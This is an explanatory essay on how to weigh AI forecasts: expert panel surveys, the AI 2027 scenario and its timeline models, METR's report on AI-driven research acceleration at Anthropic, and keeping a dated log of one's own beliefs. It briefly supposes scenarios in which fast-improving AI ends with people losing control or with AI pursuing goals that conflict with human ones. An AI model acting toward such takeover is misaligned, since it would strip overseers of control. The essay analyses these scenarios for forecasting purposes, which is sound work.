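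Another example in the post shows how much wording can matter. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. The report's author thought this was mainly a problem with very small probabilities. But wording also mattered in the AI Impacts survey of researchers, where the median dates for automating all "tasks" and all "occupations" were 69 years apart. A reader should find the exact question before using any survey result. Summaries can mislead too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the forecasting company Good Judgment made this complaint about a LEAP blog post, which it contrasted with the fuller report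 behind it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in how people describe their views.

### AGI by 2050, on certain conditions

LEAP's question about AGI, in a survey that closed in May 2026, is easier to interpret. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

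Headlines about "AGI by 2050" leave out the condition attached to the panel's answers. Multiplying each chance by 0.8 removes the condition. The answers then imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, not 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

The definition is also demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. AI could transform research years before it beats most lawyers, tax advisers and head teachers at nearly all their desk work. So the definition may explain part of the gap between the panel's forecast and Kokotajlo's, which in January put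 the median for AGI at December 2030.

The definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Unlike LEAP's definition, Metaculus's requires general robotic abilities, but it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020. It has since come much closer, although the forecast date moved later by two years in the year before February 2026. People who choose to forecast AGI on a website may expect it sooner than people whom a research institute recruits.

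LEAP's experts have also changed their minds slightly. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

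The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a later survey, from May and June 2026, on harm under different assumptions about AI progress to 2030. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. For 2050 the figures were 1 and 5 percent. Experts also expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

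Forecasts of this kind are useful to a reader of scenarios because she can combine them with her own estimate of how likely the premise is. If she gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and, for simplicity, treats everything else as slow, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. If *AI 2027* persuades her to double the chance of rapid progress, the result rises only to 5.2 percent. To go much higher, she would have to think the panel had underestimated the danger of rapid progress.

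### What follows if AI matches the best researchers

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on a premise that has no reference class. They asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI, whom METR calls experts, and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress is to speed up threefold if AI matches top human researchers.

The researchers used growth in "effective compute" to measure the speed of AI progress. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its better methods need half as much power to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

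Without any condition, the experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that AI systems outperform human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only to 20.5 percent. The superforecasters thus treated the result as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, and the experts treated it as almost no evidence. Part of the reason may be that the experts already expected the result and so would learn little from it. Both groups said they would learn little from success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, since many expected AI to master it by 2027.

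The groups remained divided over what acceleration would do to society. The researchers asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were above 18 percent for all four events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. In their written reasons, experts tended to assume that acceleration implied AGI and that AGI would transform energy use, while superforecasters pointed to physical obstacles and human intervention.

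With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, these medians could easily change in a larger survey, as METR acknowledges. The experts were also people who had chosen to forecast AI. But the survey's design is worth copying. Before reading *AI 2027*, a reader can estimate how likely AI progress is to triple in speed within two years if AI systems outperform researchers on month-long projects by the end of 2027. She can then estimate how likely a particular change in the wider world is if progress does triple in speed. As she reads, she can check whether the scenario gives her a reason to change either estimate. Models such as the AI Futures Model are meant to estimate an answer to the first question from assumptions about research.

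A reader who lacks a panel might ask an AI system such questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before that post, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. They have probably improved since, though people in the field told Alexander they thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

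### How panels have erred

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

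| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In each case AI did better than either group had thought likely. The same people expected too much from green technology, so their mistake wasn't a general distrust of new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert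 0.60 million.

Contests organised by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023 had a similar outcome. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

LEAP's experts have since made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved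 three between them, so the advance was smaller than it looks in percentages.

The experts' forecast for mathematics was further off. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the even harder Tier 4 in September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the test, had corrected many of the problems in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but the experts were evidently too cautious by several years.

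Underestimates in long-range forecasts of progress tend to come to light before overestimates, which exaggerates the pattern somewhat. If a panel's forecast for 2030 is too low, AI can surpass it in 2026, but if it is too high, nobody will know until 2030. This doesn't apply to the three test-score forecasts from the 2022 tournament, whose fixed dates have passed, so the underestimation is probably real.

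One remedy is to compare the panel's forecast with a simple continuation of the trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median did much better than a typical individual but still didn't beat the trend. In April 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 percent success, up from 1.5 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the recent doubling time for the same measure at 4.2 months, which would give about six hours by year-end. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that managed three hours and six minutes.

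A reader should therefore expect panels to underestimate how well AI will do on tests, and superforecasters usually to underestimate it more than experts do. There is no comparable record for forecasts about jobs, economic growth or catastrophe. Underestimating AI on mathematics tests doesn't show that panels are also too low on those questions, and experts can overestimate how quickly a technology spreads, as they did with green technology. How well people did on the short-range questions in 2022 was almost uncorrelated with their views of the long-range risks, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't show whom to believe about extinction.

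Suppose the reader returns to her question about economic growth. The panel's answers implied a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, and because panels have underestimated AI's abilities, she raises the chance that AI takes over research by 2040 to 30 percent. If she still puts the chance of a jump in growth at 40 percent if AI takes over research and 4.5 percent if it doesn't, the overall chance of a jump rises from about 12 percent to 15. But if she shares the superforecasters' doubts about the wider effects and cuts the 40 percent to 10, the overall chance falls to about 6. Before she opens a scenario, she could write down both estimates and a note to look most closely at what happens after AI learns to do research.

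## Quantitative models and scored predictions

A reader is already using a small model when she multiplies her probability that AI takes over research by her probability that growth jumps if it does. A model-based forecast comes from stated equations and estimated inputs, so anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the date shifts. A model also gives a range of dates, rather than the single date *AI 2027* gives for each event, and shows which assumptions the range depends on.

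Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used a very simple one to estimate when a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They call an AI this capable an Automated Coder. The model has three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding today, how quickly that help grows, and how large the speed-up must be before AI can do the whole job. If U is the speed-up, U = 1 means that AI makes no difference. The model assumes that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals:

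months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(U needed − 1) ÷ (U now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. U − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The first row below shows the team's result, and each of the other rows changes one input.

| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Automated Coder arrives |
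|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | March 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

People disagree widely about the first input. A METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, and they may well have overestimated it. Moving from 1.2 to 4 brings the date forward by 20 months. The required speed-up is just as uncertain but matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. The first two inputs are the most useful ones for a reader to check.

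Forecasters usually give each input a range instead of a single value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times to see how often each date comes up. Lifland's overall August forecast for the Automated Coder had a median of January 2030, with a 10 percent chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after October 2070.

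### The first model and its critic

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder". This AI would match the output a company would have if it multiplied its coders by 30 and each was as good as its best one and worked 30 times as fast. One version of the model extrapolated from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It allowed for the possibility that each doubling of this length takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

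In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal attacked this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together, however many there are, bring the total to only

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI on this curve can complete tasks of any length after 45 months. The formula for that date doesn't include the length of task that AI can manage today, so the date is the same whether AI starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. Titotal argued that the team had given little reason for choosing the curve, that it fitted past data poorly, and that parts of the code didn't match the written description.

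Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the code, but he continued to defend an accelerating curve. The team argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. That is a good argument that the trend will bend, but it doesn't show when or how sharply.

At the end of 2025 the team replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists faults in the old one, including a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model also unintentionally assumed that software research doesn't get harder as the easy discoveries run out. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Weaker effects from early automation accounted for about two of the five years. New estimates of the inputs,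 slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about a year each.

Most of the five-year change came from repairing equations, and the team said these repairs had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Lifland had partly allowed for errors in the first model. It gave him a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own forecast was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

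### From coding to research to feedback

The first of the AI Futures Model's three stages ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. To forecast that point, the model originally extended METR's trend to a task length that the team guessed would be enough. It then adjusted for the possibility that money, chips and staff would grow more slowly, that AI would speed up its own development, and that the trend would bend upwards by itself. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34 percent of the tasks in the collection that supplies most of METR's measurements have public solutions, which AI models have almost certainly seen in training. In August 2026 the team added two alternatives to the METR trend, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on AI companies' revenue.

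The second stage is about what the team calls "research taste", the judgment needed to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher in judgment and makes all human researchers unnecessary. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but each experiment still takes computing power, so a shortage of chips can cancel much of the gain. The length of this stage depends mainly on how severe that shortage is, how good AI's research judgment already is when coding is automated, and how fast that judgment improves.

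In the third stage, AI researchers build better AI researchers. The crucial question is whether each doubling of their contribution to the speed of research takes more or less time than the last. Let b be the ratio between one doubling time and the one before it. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take

6 × (1 − b⁵) ÷ (1 − b) months

With b = 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* model, five doublings take about 17 months, and an endless series would take only 20 months. With b = 1.2, each doubling is slower than the last, and five take 45 months. When the team considered research judgment alone, with no extra computing power, Lifland's median inputs gave b = 1.2. But b was below 1 in 38 percent of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17 percent.

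The value of b depends largely on estimates of how quickly AI's research judgment improves as models get stronger and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The team estimated the first from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. It had no observations of AI researchers improving themselves to base either estimate on. Growing computing power also speeds up this stage, so even with b above 1 the full model can reach superintelligence in a few years. In December Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder.

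### How the team's forecasts moved

The team has used several milestones, and a summary that calls them all "AGI" can make its record look more or less consistent than it is. The dates below are medians, except in the last row.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
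| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Likely during 2027 |

The first row has no entry for Kokotajlo because his better-known median of 2028 was for AGI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the earlier dates in April 2026. METR had revised its test and measured new models, and the trend had continued at its faster recent pace. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was a judgment, which may be sensible, but it brought the model's date forward just as a measurement would have.

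The November forecast is for a milestone that normally comes after the Automated Coder, so the change was larger than it appears in the table. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. Lifland's median at that time was January 2030 even for automated coding. Within three months, his expected date for the harder milestone had moved at least two years earlier.

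### Scoring the scenario

People can also check a dated scenario's predictions without a model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the AI Futures Project published in February 2026, estimated that events overall were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. This figure compares how far AI had advanced with how far it advances in the story over the same period. For example, if a test score rises by 40 points in the story and by 26 in reality, the pace is 65 percent.

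A pace can be converted into a date. In the story, coding is almost fully automated in early 2027, just under two years after publication. At 65 percent of that speed, this would take about three years and happen in 2028, as the team pointed out in April. In August, Lifland and his co-authors re-estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own work, and a result of 65 percent suggests that they weren't especially generous. The exercise is a weak test because a sceptic would also have predicted AI agents that impress in demonstrations and bungle ordinary jobs, as they do in the story's version of 2025. Nearly all the disputed parts of *AI 2027* happen after AI starts to speed up its own development, so the accuracy of predictions about 2025 is little evidence about those parts. It is also wrong to extend the story at a constant pace, because its events accelerate.

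### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provided far better evidence about acceleration. It examined whether AI progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had sped up and how much of any change was due to AI. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on training and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

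METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its staff disagreed, though most who worked on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled.

The clearest public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use.

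METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. People were still directing the work and using AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

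Employees gave much larger figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's progress. A researcher who writes programs 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run them.

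METR also looked for obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments, and found no significant ones. But its view of these obstacles had changed several times as it received more information, and it said it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

### The redactions and other grounds for doubt

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The reasoning behind the 80 percent figure is largely missing, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have reached the same number. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying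 the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to measure.

A conclusion can be true even when its evidence has been redacted, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models. It also criticised Anthropic, its host, finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the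 public version put the speed-up below 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. It is hard to say which answer would have suited Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like fast progress, but a high figure would also bring it closer to a safety threshold that carries obligations.

Some doubts would remain even if METR had published everything. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on those tasks. METR also considered that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The choice of measure also matters. Epoch AI's earlier study *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing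 before answering, but no acceleration on a fourth.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising but described the best case against it. Someone who looks only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and ran at the same rate before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump would give no reason to expect another.

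METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become. A reader who gives the report less weight because of the redactions should stay closer to her earlier estimate rather than move towards zero acceleration.

### A result the model had called unlikely

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared METR's estimate with their own forecasts. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, the speed-up from AI if it accounts for 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's from August, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They also estimated that the real world was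 five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, which means the scenario had come closer than the improved model.

The team then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in speed-ups that employees report | Mid-2028 |
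| Continue the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in extra speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming AI can keep accelerating through software alone | During 2027 |
| Use the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method discards every simulated future in which AI is speeding up progress by some other amount in November 2026. The futures that remain are a small part of the original forecast. When a model gives a result less than a 4 percent chance and the result happens, either something unusual has occurred or the model is wrong. Suppose a reader was 90 percent sure that the model was sound, and thinks a better model would have given the result a 30 percent chance. The two explanations then have weights of 0.9 × 0.04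 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030. Her confidence in the model should fall to 0.036 ÷ 0.066, or about 55 percent, and she should trust the February 2027 date less as a result. The team also looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. It published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the new modelling might contain errors.

The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on METR's central figures. If AI's share is still 80 percent, a true acceleration of 1.3 makes AI's contribution 1.3^0.8, or only about 1.23, while an acceleration of 3 makes it about 2.4. The reader can treat the forecast as conditional on the middle of a wide range being right.

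She also has to adjust for the team's assumption that nobody would deliberately slow development by a substantial amount, since the team was itself calling for a pause. If she thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and that there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year, her overall figure is 0.75 × 60 percent, or 45 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written a second essay about slowing frontier AI development, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's essay is some reason to set the chance of a slowdown above zero.

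On 10 November Anthropic also stated, in a document for investors, that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's reason, that it expected this of future models and had not observed it in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. The announcement adds a little to METR's report, but it probably rests on much of the same internal data, and companies have legal reasons to list more risks for investors rather than fewer. METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had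 crossed an early warning threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. By 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) had brought the estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration to a general audience, but this repeats the estimate and is not further evidence for it.

### A model by a scenario's own authors

The same people wrote *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, so the model is a weak check on the scenario, and agreement between the two mostly shows that the team is consistent. The team chose which processes to model and which milestones to forecast, and it says that only some of the inputs come from data, while the rest are intuitive guesses. If the team has overestimated how fast AI's research judgment will improve, both the scenario and the model will contain that mistake.

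Agreement between the team's methods calls for the same caution. In August the team found that METR's task lengths, coding speed-ups and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and called this somewhat encouraging. But the three methods differ only in how they set the amount of progress that automated coding requires, and share the rest of the model. Of the methods used in November, the straight-line projection of research judgment was a simplified version of the same model, and several others relied on data from Anthropic.

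Still, a model that isn't independent can give its authors results they didn't expect. In December 2025, eight months after the team published a famous story about 2027, this model led them to predict dates years later than before. The team has put the model online, where critics can change any input. It had also published the code for the earlier version, which allowed titotal to find errors in it.

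Models by other people are a better check. Davidson's earlier and more detailed model gave 2040 for AGI when he built it, and the AI Futures Project reports that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034 with its median inputs. These models share some methods, but different people chose the structure and the inputs. METR's report is more independent still, because METR didn't write the scenario and worked from data that the AI Futures Project had never seen.

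### When the first part of a story comes true

Suppose a reader divides a scenario into two parts. The first is that AI greatly speeds up AI research by the end of 2027, and the second is everything that follows, ending in people losing control. Before November she gave the first part a 30 percent chance, and the second a 20 percent chance if the first happened. After reading METR's report she raises the first to 60 percent. With these invented figures, the whole scenario goes from

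0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percent

to

0.60 × 0.20 = 12 percent

Her estimate for the whole story has doubled from 6 to 12 percent, which is a serious change. If the outcome is a catastrophe, it could justify twice the effort to prevent it. But the whole story is still unlikely on her figures, and even certainty about the first part would raise her estimate only to 20 percent. Someone who says that *AI 2027* is coming true, and now expects its ending, is treating the 60 percent chance of the first part as the chance of the whole story. It would also be a mistake to stay at 6 percent because nobody has lost control of anything.

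The 20 percent should change only if the new evidence also affects how likely the later events are once the first part has happened. METR found no clear obstacle to further progress, so acceleration looks more likely to continue once it starts, as it does in the story. A reader who therefore raises the 20 percent to 25 gets 15 percent for the whole story. Other evidence could lower the 20 percent. The story depends on a Chinese rival being only months behind, and if Anthropic's speed-up relies on internal models that nobody else has, its lead may grow and leave more time for safety work. However, the AI Futures Project expects that China could probably steal the method. Lowering the 20 percent to 15 would bring the whole story down to 9 percent.

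The report contains almost nothing about whether fast-improving systems would develop goals that conflict with ours, or whether a committee would vote to continue after seeing warning signs. It does show that Kokotajlo's team was right to take early acceleration seriously when many forecasters didn't. That is a reason to read the team's arguments about the later premises more closely, but the team could judge the speed of research well and still be no better than anyone else at predicting what governments will do.

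## Keeping a record of your own beliefs

A belief log is a dated written record of the probabilities a reader assigns before and after reading a scenario. It takes about half an hour and a sheet of paper. Without one, she has to rely on memory, and people remember their earlier opinions badly once they have heard how things turned out.

Arkes (1988) describes an experiment in which 15 physicians read a real case history and estimated the probability of four diagnoses. Researchers told other physicians which diagnosis was correct and asked what probability they would have given it from the same case history without knowing. Their answers were higher than the first group's estimates. This is called hindsight bias, and warning people about it has mostly failed to prevent it. The bias may be weaker in someone who has read *AI 2027*, because she hasn't learned how the decade ends. But if she writes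 down her estimate before reading the scenario, she doesn't have to rely on her memory of it.

### Before reading

The reader starts by choosing three to five questions, each with a date and a source that will settle it. It helps if an expert panel or a forecasting website covers the same question, so that she can compare its figure with her own. "Will AI transform work?" meets none of these conditions. "Will American unemployment be above 8 percent in June 2028?" has a date and an official source, and it bears directly on the Citrini memo. LEAP's question about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success is another good choice. At least two of the questions should have answers within a year, so that she can start learning about her own judgement soon.

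She writes down her own guess for each question, looks up base rates and panel forecasts, and then settles on a figure. She notes her main reason beside it, along with one thing that would change her mind.

After reading, she answers the same questions again before she looks at her first answers. She lists everything she learned that counts as evidence and gives each item a likelihood ratio. A week later she answers the questions a third time.

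### An invented example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 15 percent chance that AI will do most remote work (the paid work that people did from home computers in 2025) by the end of 2030. After reading a long scenario, the reader puts the chance at 35 percent. The figures and facts in this example are invented.

She finds two facts in the scenario that she didn't know. The first is that AI agents completed most of a month's bookkeeping without help in a trial at an accounting firm. She thinks there is a 65 percent chance that somebody would have reported such a trial by now if AI is going to do most remote work by 2030, and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 65 ÷ 50, or 1.3. The second is that more companies than she expected said in a survey that they planned to hire fewer contractors. She puts the chances of such a survey result at 55 and 50 percent, for a ratio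 of 1.1.

Her first estimate of 15 percent equals odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. By Bayes' rule, the two facts raise the odds to 0.176 × 1.3 × 1.1, or 0.252, which is a probability of about 20 percent. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the facts are independent evidence. If the survey had asked companies that had just read about the trial, she should count the two facts as little more than one.

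| Entry in the log | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 15% | 0.18 |
| What the two facts justify | 20% | 0.25 |
| Straight after reading | 35% | 0.54 |
| A week later | 30% | 0.43 |

Right after reading, her odds were about three times as high as before, but the facts justify raising them by only 43 percent. The other 15 percentage points of the rise in her probability need an explanation.

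A change in a reader's beliefs after reading a scenario may come from the vividness of the story. She can test this by rewriting the scenario's case in five plain sentences, without characters, scenes or dates, and asking how far those sentences would have moved her. If they would hardly have moved her, the storytelling probably caused most of the change.

She may also have learned an argument and forgotten to list it. Perhaps she read in the scenario that once an AI system can operate ordinary office software, a company can use it for hundreds of kinds of job without building a new system for each. She had overlooked this argument, and although it isn't new evidence, she thinks it would have raised her first odds by half. Multiplying 0.252 by 1.5 gives odds of 0.378, or a probability of 27 percent.

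Her first estimate may also have been too low. Suppose she wrote 15 percent in a hurry, and the panel forecasts available that day pointed to 25. Starting from 25 percent, the two facts raise her estimate to 32 percent, and most of the gap disappears. She should leave the 15 in the log and add the 25 on a new line with the reason for it. Only reasons she could have found before reading count, because otherwise hindsight bias would let her justify any starting figure. She also has to avoid using one reason twice. If the argument about office software persuades her that 15 percent was too low, and she both starts from 25 percent and multiplies by 1.5 for that argument, she ends up at 42 percent, which is higher than the estimate the story had led her to.

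In this example, she decides that the argument is sound and that 15 percent was a fair starting point, so she settles on 27 percent. Her estimate a week later was 30 percent, which is close enough.

Waiting a week is an imperfect test of a changed estimate. The effect of a frightening scene may fade in that time, but you may also forget good reasons for the change. Unsupported beliefs can also last the week. In a 1983 study by the psychologist Craig Anderson, people who had explained why a social theory might be true were still more confident in it a week later. So an estimate that is still 35 percent after a week needs supporting reasons in the log.

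### Explaining how it could turn out otherwise

Before she settles on a figure, the reader should also try to argue for a different outcome. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this on two common errors: judging new evidence on social issues by whether it suits one's views, and checking an impression of somebody's personality by looking for signs that it is right. The 150 people in the two experiments made smaller errors when instructions or materials led them to consider the opposite possibility. Asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible helped less. For each item on her list, the reader can ask whether she would find it equally convincing if it pointed to slower progress.

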